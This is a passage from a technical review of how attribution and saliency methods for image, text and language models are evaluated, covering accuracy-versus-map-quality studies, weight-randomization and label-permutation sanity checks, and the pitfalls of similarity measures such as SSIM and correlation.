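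The ranking of methods seems less sensitive to training time. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) compared eight methods by removing the most or least important pixels from images. The ranking was very consistent between stages of the same training run, but could differ greatly between network designs, datasets and removal orders. This is compatible with the decline on molecules, because every method's maps can get worse while the ranking stays the same.

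### Accuracy and map quality in image networks

Two larger studies compared map quality across image networks with different accuracies. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) tested nine attribution methods on 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Five were standard networks, and five were "robust" networks with the same designs, trained only on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a network fail. The other two were versions of ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and adversarial images.

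The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary test images and on adversarial ones, which served as their test of performance outside the usual distribution. To judge the maps, they checked whether they highlighted the main object, using boxes that people had drawn around it. These are the results for ResNet-50, with localization averaged over the nine methods:

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Localization |
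|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 0.4% | worst |
| Both, weaker attack in training | 77.3% | 69.0% | between |
| Both, stronger attack in training | 77.0% | 73.6% | between |
| Adversarial only | 56.3% | 36.1% | best |

Localization did not track accuracy on either ordinary or adversarial images. The network whose maps localized best was by far the least accurate on ordinary images and ranked only third on adversarial ones.

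The result also depended on the attribution method. Although the robust networks were 11 to 21 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the standard networks across the five designs, maps from gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients (IG), located the object significantly better in the robust networks. CAM and Grad-CAM maps showed no significant difference between the robust and standard networks.

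The methods may still have represented the networks accurately. Training on adversarial images may make a network rely more on the object and less on fine texture or background, and attributions that localize the object better would then be correct.

Nourelahi and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and localization across all 12 networks. With so few networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

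They did find a strong correlation between accuracy and Insertion, another common score. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, highest-scoring first, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a low average is good.

The correlation with Insertion is weak evidence about the quality of the maps, because the Insertion and Deletion scores both depend on the network's confidence, as fidelity+ does. The standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. If their maps were equally good and their probabilities rose and fell in the same proportions, both scores would be 37% lower for the robust network, making it look worse by Insertion and better by Deletion. The team found this pattern in all five designs. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with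 the Deletion score.

Anyone who compares ordinary networks by Insertion could therefore conclude that maps improve with accuracy when only confidence has increased.

### A measure for comparing different networks

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a score that does not depend directly on confidence. It works as follows:

1. Continue training an ImageNet network on a mixture of intact images and images with one of 16 square patches blanked out, so that missing patches are no longer unusual for it.
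2. Blank out each patch of a test image in turn and record how far the raw class score falls.
3. Add up the attribution map's scores within each patch.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the falls and the sums, and average it over all test images.

Higher confidence does not by itself raise a network's score, because the correlation uses only the order of the patches. On ResNet-50, IG scored 0.196 with a baseline of zeros and 0.255 with a uniform baseline, the best result among the general methods. Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and the plain gradient 0.127. All of these scores are low, since the maximum is 1.

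More accurate networks generally had lower scores. For most methods, scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers and as their layers became wider. Scores were higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lowest on ViT-B/16, a transformer that was the most accurate of the three. Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found an apparent negative correlation, which they interpret as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

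Redundancy offers another explanation. Suppose a network recognizes a dog from either its head (x₁) or its paws (x₂), and a third patch (x₃) adds a little evidence:

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃

With the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, IG gives the patches scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up correctly to 1.3. But blanking out only the head or only the paws changes nothing, because the other is enough. Blanking out the third patch lowers the output by 0.3. The two rankings are opposite, so this IG map would get the worst possible score, −1, even though it reasonably credits both the head and the paws.

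The accuracies that Hesse and colleagues report fit this explanation. For each image, they also blanked out the patch whose loss did the most damage:

| Network | Accuracy, intact images | Accuracy, worst patch missing | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 43.4% | 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | 55.9% | 22 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | 57.5% | 21 |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | 46.3% | 26 |
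| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | 64.6% | 18 |

Attribution methods scored lower on networks that depended less on any single patch, both among the ResNets and among the three different designs. Attribution methods may therefore score lower on better networks partly because those networks can use many parts of an image interchangeably. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats each patch separately, which real networks do not necessarily do.

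BagNet-33 treats small patches of an image mostly separately and adds up the evidence from each. Its own maps scored 0.797, far above any method applied to ResNet-50, but its accuracy was only 68.4%.

Accuracy also cannot explain every difference in the scores. Removing batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, raised the scores of all the methods examined on ResNet-50 while lowering its accuracy by less than two points. Design choices like this affect both accuracy and the scores, so a correlation across a dozen networks does not show that greater accuracy makes maps worse.

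Repeating the additional training with five random seeds barely changed the scores. The ECG results may differ because those networks started from scratch, whereas these five all started from the same trained weights. An average over thousands of images can also stay stable while the individual maps vary.

### The best method depends on the network

A 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, extended such comparisons to newer model designs and medical images. They tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which has a similar transformer but was trained to match images with captions. The images came from ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including tissue samples, retinal scans and ultrasound.

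They ranked the methods by six measures, including Insertion, Deletion and how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Averaging their ranks equally over ImageNet and the five types of medical image gives these results, where 1 would be best and 11 worst:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Occlusion | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
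| Integrated gradients | 5.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, but by only 0.3 ranks, and did worse than average on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM was clearly the best method on ViT-Base, while occlusion led on CLIP. IG was close to the average rank of 6 throughout. Ranks also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM averaged a rank of 2.7 for ImageNet photographs but 7.8 for CT scans. The best method for one network or type of image may therefore not be the best for another.

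These ranks cannot show whether better networks have better maps. The average rank of 11 methods within a network is always 6, even if every map from that network is worse than every map from another. Kowsar and colleagues also excluded networks with an AUC below 0.80, images that a network classified wrongly, and two chest X-ray datasets, the latter mainly because severe class imbalance led to degenerate predictions. These choices make sense for comparing methods on working networks, but they remove the cases in which a faithful map should look worst.

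### A correlation based on three language models

The most direct claim that explanations track performance in ordinary models comes from a paper on language models, *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025). It introduced a method that scores the words of a prompt. The method creates many altered versions of the prompt, measures how far the meaning of the model's answer shifts each time, and fits a simple linear model to these shifts. Each word's coefficient is its attribution score.

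The team chose ten prompts and marked the words they considered critical as the correct answer. They then compared three measures of attribution accuracy with the models' published accuracy on an outside benchmark:

| Model | Published accuracy | Attribution AUROC | Attribution accuracy | Attribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 68.8% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
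| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The Pearson correlations with published accuracy were 0.994 for AUROC, 0.804 for attribution accuracy and 0.802 for F1. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that such attribution scores can be a practical proxy for a model's overall reliability.

Three models are far too few to support this. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, the chance that three points produce a correlation at least as strong as r, in either direction, is

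1 − (2/π) · arcsin |r|

The p-value is 7% for the correlation of 0.994 and 41% for the other two, so none of them is statistically significant. The standard confidence interval formula does not work with three models because it divides by √(n − 3), which is zero.

The correlation of 0.994 is effectively a comparison of Claude 2.1 with LLaMA and GPT-3.5, which differ by only 1.2 percentage points in published accuracy and have the same rounded AUROC. When two of three points nearly coincide, the correlation will be close to 1 or −1. Even if map quality were unrelated to performance, the most accurate model would have the best maps one time in three. Rounding also affects the correlation, since AUROCs of 0.835, 0.845 and 0.875 would round to the same published values but could lower it to 0.94.

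The result also depends on the choice of measure. Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the set of important words overlapped before and after a trivial addition to the prompt. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for LLaMA and 0.44 for Claude. By this measure, the most accurate model had the least stable explanations. The correlation between overlap and published accuracy is −0.44, which is equally weak evidence.

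Even with more models, the comparison would be limited by how it defines a correct attribution. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the words expected to matter were "meaning" and "life". A high score shows that the model's answer changes when these words change, which is little evidence that the model answers factual questions correctly. A stronger test would compute attributions for the benchmark questions themselves. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

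## Studies that test the tests

A test of attribution methods can fail a good method or pass a useless one. Most published criticism of such tests concerns weight randomization, which Adebayo and colleagues popularized along with label permutation in 2018. Some of that criticism applies equally to label permutation.

Weight randomization tests an attribution method without retraining the network. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the attribution maps with the originals after each step. If the maps hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. A network with random weights can't do anything useful, unlike one trained on permuted labels, which has at least memorised its training images.

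Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in an early paper on the test, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. They suspected that the maps mostly reflected the lower layers, where a network's design strongly affects what it responds to.

### Similarity that comes from the image

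Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* that, for IG, the similarity came from how Adebayo's group compared the maps. On 50 MNIST digits, the rank correlation for absolute IG scores stayed near 1 as more layers became random. It fell to 0 when the scores kept their signs.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels, which get an IG score of zero in any network, and compared the absolute scores of the rest. The correlation now dropped as soon as the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4. IG multiplies by each pixel's brightness, so grey pixels at the edge of a stroke tend to get lower scores than white ones in both maps. When they multiplied digits by pairs of random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424, so two maps can have a correlation of about 0.42 even when the networks contribute nothing.

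This criticism carries over fully to label permutation, because the black pixels and the brightness belong to the image and not to the network.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the effect of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the IG formula by removing it. On photographs, this cut the SSIM between maps before and after weight randomization by about half. They also trained a network on MNIST with permuted labels. The digit stayed visible in ordinary IG maps, but the maps without the factor looked random.

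The factor made little difference for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, and IG maps changed under both weight randomization and label permutation, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. A word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers, so positive and negative scores can cancel, and the list has no visible outline that could remain in the map. The evidence is thin, with averages over only ten examples, but it suggests that IG's problem with digits doesn't extend to every kind of data.

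They recommend computing maps with and without the factor. Users should know that the second version lacks completeness.

### Images with only one place to look

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. An MNIST image contains a single digit on an empty background, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do the same. Similar saliency maps for the two networks would then be correct.

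Suppose an object covers 20 of the 100 patches in an image, and both networks respond equally to all of it and to nothing else. Their maps have a cosine similarity of 1. Now add a second object of the same size that is irrelevant to the label. The trained network's map should mark 20 patches, but the random network may respond to all 40, which lowers the similarity to

20 / √(20 · 40) = 0.71

In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network:

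- In the first, the network had to recognise whether half of a digit was missing.
- In the second, each picture showed a digit, often with a rectangle or circle added. One network named the digit and another identified the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, the network saw two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Its accuracy was about 77%.

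Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all three tasks. In the third task, the trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both photographs.

Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and did not score them. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the BlockMNIST experiment, where gradient maps highlighted an uninformative block next to the digit. But it shows that a failure on MNIST isn't enough to reject a method everywhere. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise attributes such failures to a particular combination of network, method and task. Someone working with single-object images still has reason to avoid guided backpropagation, because its maps of those images can look right whatever the network has learned.

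The experiments covered only weight randomization, though the argument extends to label permutation. On MNIST, even a network that memorises permuted labels has to use the strokes, so its maps may resemble those of a network trained on the true labels. Pairs of photographs would make a fairer test. A network could memorise permuted labels from either photograph, so its maps should spread over both, while a network trained on the true labels should need only one.

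### Layers that keep what they learned

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the results of two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly under weight randomization, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG in a test that blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of a photograph and measured how far the network's output fell.

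Part of the explanation is that randomization starts with the top layers, while the lower layers still have their learned weights. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the top layers are randomized.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose a randomised unit receives input from two equally large groups of units, and every activation in the first group is five times as strong as those in the second. If the random weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one only about 13% of the time. If a skip connection copies signals past a layer, randomising that layer may change little. Binder and colleagues found that after such a change, a ResNet-34's scores for 1,000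 classes were still clearly correlated with its original scores, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent this network.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared randomising a network's layers starting from the output with starting from the input. Randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy on ImageNet to chance, but the maps changed faster when randomisation started near the input. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual output-first order, responded much more in the input-first order, although the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

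This objection applies to label permutation if both networks start from the same pretrained weights, and most strongly if the experimenter retrains only the last layers. It does not apply if the second network learns from scratch, because none of that network's layers keep the original weights.

### Similarity measures that reward noise

The other part of the explanation concerns the measure of similarity. For each patch of two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

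(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given average scores and as long as the covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected absolute SSIM. Random noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result in a test that looks for low similarity.

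The same problem affects correlations. Suppose a method's maps from before and after the damage have a correlation of 0.6. Now add unrelated noise to each map, with the same variance as the map. The covariance stays the same but the variances double, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The method appears more sensitive to the network, although its maps now contain less information. Gradient maps have a lot of such noise because the slopes of deep ReLU networks vary erratically. The label permutation test has the same bias because it uses the same measures.

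Rescaling is another source of error. Early studies rescaled each map using its lowest and highest scores, so a single extreme pixel can squeeze the other scores into a narrow range. Hedström and colleagues, like Binder's group, instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared score, which depends less on any single pixel.

Examples from 2026 show how far the measures can diverge:

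- In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps of a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of a network became random, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56.
- In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer's built-in maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization. Yet the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, when chance alone would give 10%.

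The second case has a simple explanation. If two unrelated maps have only positive scores, with mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

m² / (m² + s²)

When s is a fifth of m, this is 0.96, so a smooth, positive map will look stable by this measure even if its brightest patches have all moved.

### Two repaired versions of weight randomization

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This removes some of the noise that made gradient methods look good. The similarity scores of gradient methods rose the most, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this noise seems to account for a small part of the differences.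 Smooth MPRT takes much more computation, and it evaluates smoothed maps that a user of the plain gradient would never see. Experimenters could use it in the same way with permuted labels.

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random:

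(H after − H before) / H before

Suppose a trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, so its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads evenly over ten bins, its entropy is 2.30, and the result is about 6.1. A random-attribution control has nearly the same high entropy for both networks, so its result is close to 0.

The control ranked lower under this version than under the original, as it should, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each fell slightly below it in some settings. Guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. No method was best in every setting.

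Entropy can be misleading too. If damage moves a map's bright region from the dog to the grass without changing the distribution of scores, the result is 0 even though the map is very different. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP (a similar method based on Shapley values) gave constant maps for a fully randomised ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on any region of the image. Those maps were correct, but a constant map has an entropy of 0, so Efficient MPRT would give −1, the lowest possible result.

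This version is also harder to transfer to label permutation because it assumes that a random network's output is more uncertain and that its maps should therefore be more complex. A network that has memorised permuted labels can be very confident, so there is less reason to expect higher entropy.

Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of all three versions by disturbing the inputs and the networks slightly or severely. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances and different results after severe ones. The original version was never the best in 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small. All three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

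They also note that every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if the only requirement is that the maps respond to the weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomization only for this pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Why change alone is not enough

Grading attribution methods as pass or fail removes the incentive to add noise, but a method that assigns random scores still passes. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the rank correlation between two sets of random scores lies between −0.07 and 0.07 about 95% of the time. This holds whether the second network has random weights, was trained on permuted labels, or is the same as the first.

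Comparing two maps from the same network would expose this dummy, because it produces a different map each time. But another dummy could seed its random number generator with the network's weights. It would always produce the same map for the same network and image, and a completely different one after any change to the weights. Its maps would therefore depend on the model without explaining anything about it.

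A second requirement can rule out such methods. Maps from two networks that learned the true labels should be more similar to each other than to maps from a network that learned permuted labels:

| Method | Two networks with true labels | True against permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0 |
| Edge detector | 1 | 1 |
| Useful method | higher | lower |

Only the useful method shows a difference. This requirement can wrongly count against a good method if equally accurate networks rely on different evidence. It also can't show that the maps mark the right parts of the input. Checking that requires data where the right parts are already known, such as the simulated EEG that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used to find Grad-CAM's weakness.

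### Quality measures that disagree

When the correct answer isn't known, researchers often use other measures of map quality, such as Insertion and Deletion. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) examined how well 13 such measures agree. They used 14 attribution methods and 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets.

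Correlations between most measures were low, but different versions of the same measure agreed better. Deletion scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.87 between a version that replaced pixels with the average colour and one that blurred them. The correlation was only 0.54 between the versions of Insertion that used the average colour and random values.

Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations within each attribution method and then averaged them. A low value therefore means that two measures disagree about which images a method explains well, though random error in either measure would also lower it. It does not directly show that the measures rank the methods differently.

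Their comparison of methods gives more direct evidence. On large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better than DeepLift and DeepSHAP on some measures and worse on others, probably because the first two produce coarse maps and the other two detailed ones. Results also varied between datasets. By most measures, DeepSHAP beat DeepLift, which needs much less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but did worse on most MNIST digits.

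A measure can also give a high score to a deliberately absurd map. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes one such map, Fake-CAM, which outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a small trial on the user's own data, with a random control, to find measures that rank methods consistently and don't duplicate each other. But consistency alone doesn't make a measure suitable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that developers must justify their choice by the purpose of the explanation. They examine the notices in which US lenders must give rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Even there, they find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure and leaves others open.

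### Reading a similarity between a ceiling and a floor

To interpret a similarity of 0.2 after damage, we need to know how similar two maps from sound networks would be and how similar two unrelated maps would be. Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, measured both for six image networks that classify cattle in photographs as healthy or as having one of two diseases. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final layer, 25 times for each network.

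The ceiling was the correlation between maps from two halves of the 25 final layers, which ranged from 0.950 to 0.983. The floor was the correlation between each map and the map of a different image from the same class. Replacing the final layer's weights with random ones reduced the correlation with the original maps to between 0.025 and 0.191, which was below the floor for two of the networks.

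By contrast, another method, LeGrad, produced nearly the same maps after Valerio and Ticona randomised the last block of layers in the three transformers. This changed the predicted class for 4 to 8 of 12 images, but LeGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.938 to 0.958 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.122 or less only when the whole network was random. Valerio and Ticona therefore illustrated their paper with maps from the other method. No vet had marked the diseased areas in the photographs, so the study can't show whether those maps are correct.

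The choice of ceiling and floor affects how the results are interpreted. The ceiling is high partly because all 25 final layers shared the same pretrained network. Arends and colleagues found much lower agreement when they retrained whole networks on heart recordings. A floor based on a different photograph can be too low, because that photograph doesn't share the original's outline and background. For IG, a better floor uses the same image with unrelated weights, as in the calculation that gave 0.42.

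*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather forecasts, used spatial noise as the baseline for its correlations. After full weight randomization, the correlations were at or below this baseline. The strength of the IG maps, measured as spatial energy, also fell to about 0.006% of its original value. A correlation does not show this drop because it does not depend on the overall size of the scores.

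The same approach works for label permutation. Suppose an experimenter compares absolute IG scores on MNIST, leaving out the black pixels. Two networks trained on the true labels give maps with a correlation of 0.80, which is the ceiling. The floor is 0.42. A network trained on permuted labels gives maps with a correlation of 0.48 to the originals. Its position between floor and ceiling is

(0.48 − 0.42) / (0.80 − 0.42) = 0.16

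IG passes on this scale because its maps have lost 84% of the similarity that the image alone can't explain, even though 0.48 on its own looks like a moderate resemblance and perhaps a failure. If the ceiling were only 0.50, the same 0.48 would be at 0.75 on the scale, and the difference of 0.02 between the score and the ceiling could easily be chance. The ceiling and the floor are both 0 for random scores and both 1 for an edge detector. Because the two limits are equal in each case, the experimenter can reject both methods before permuting any labels.
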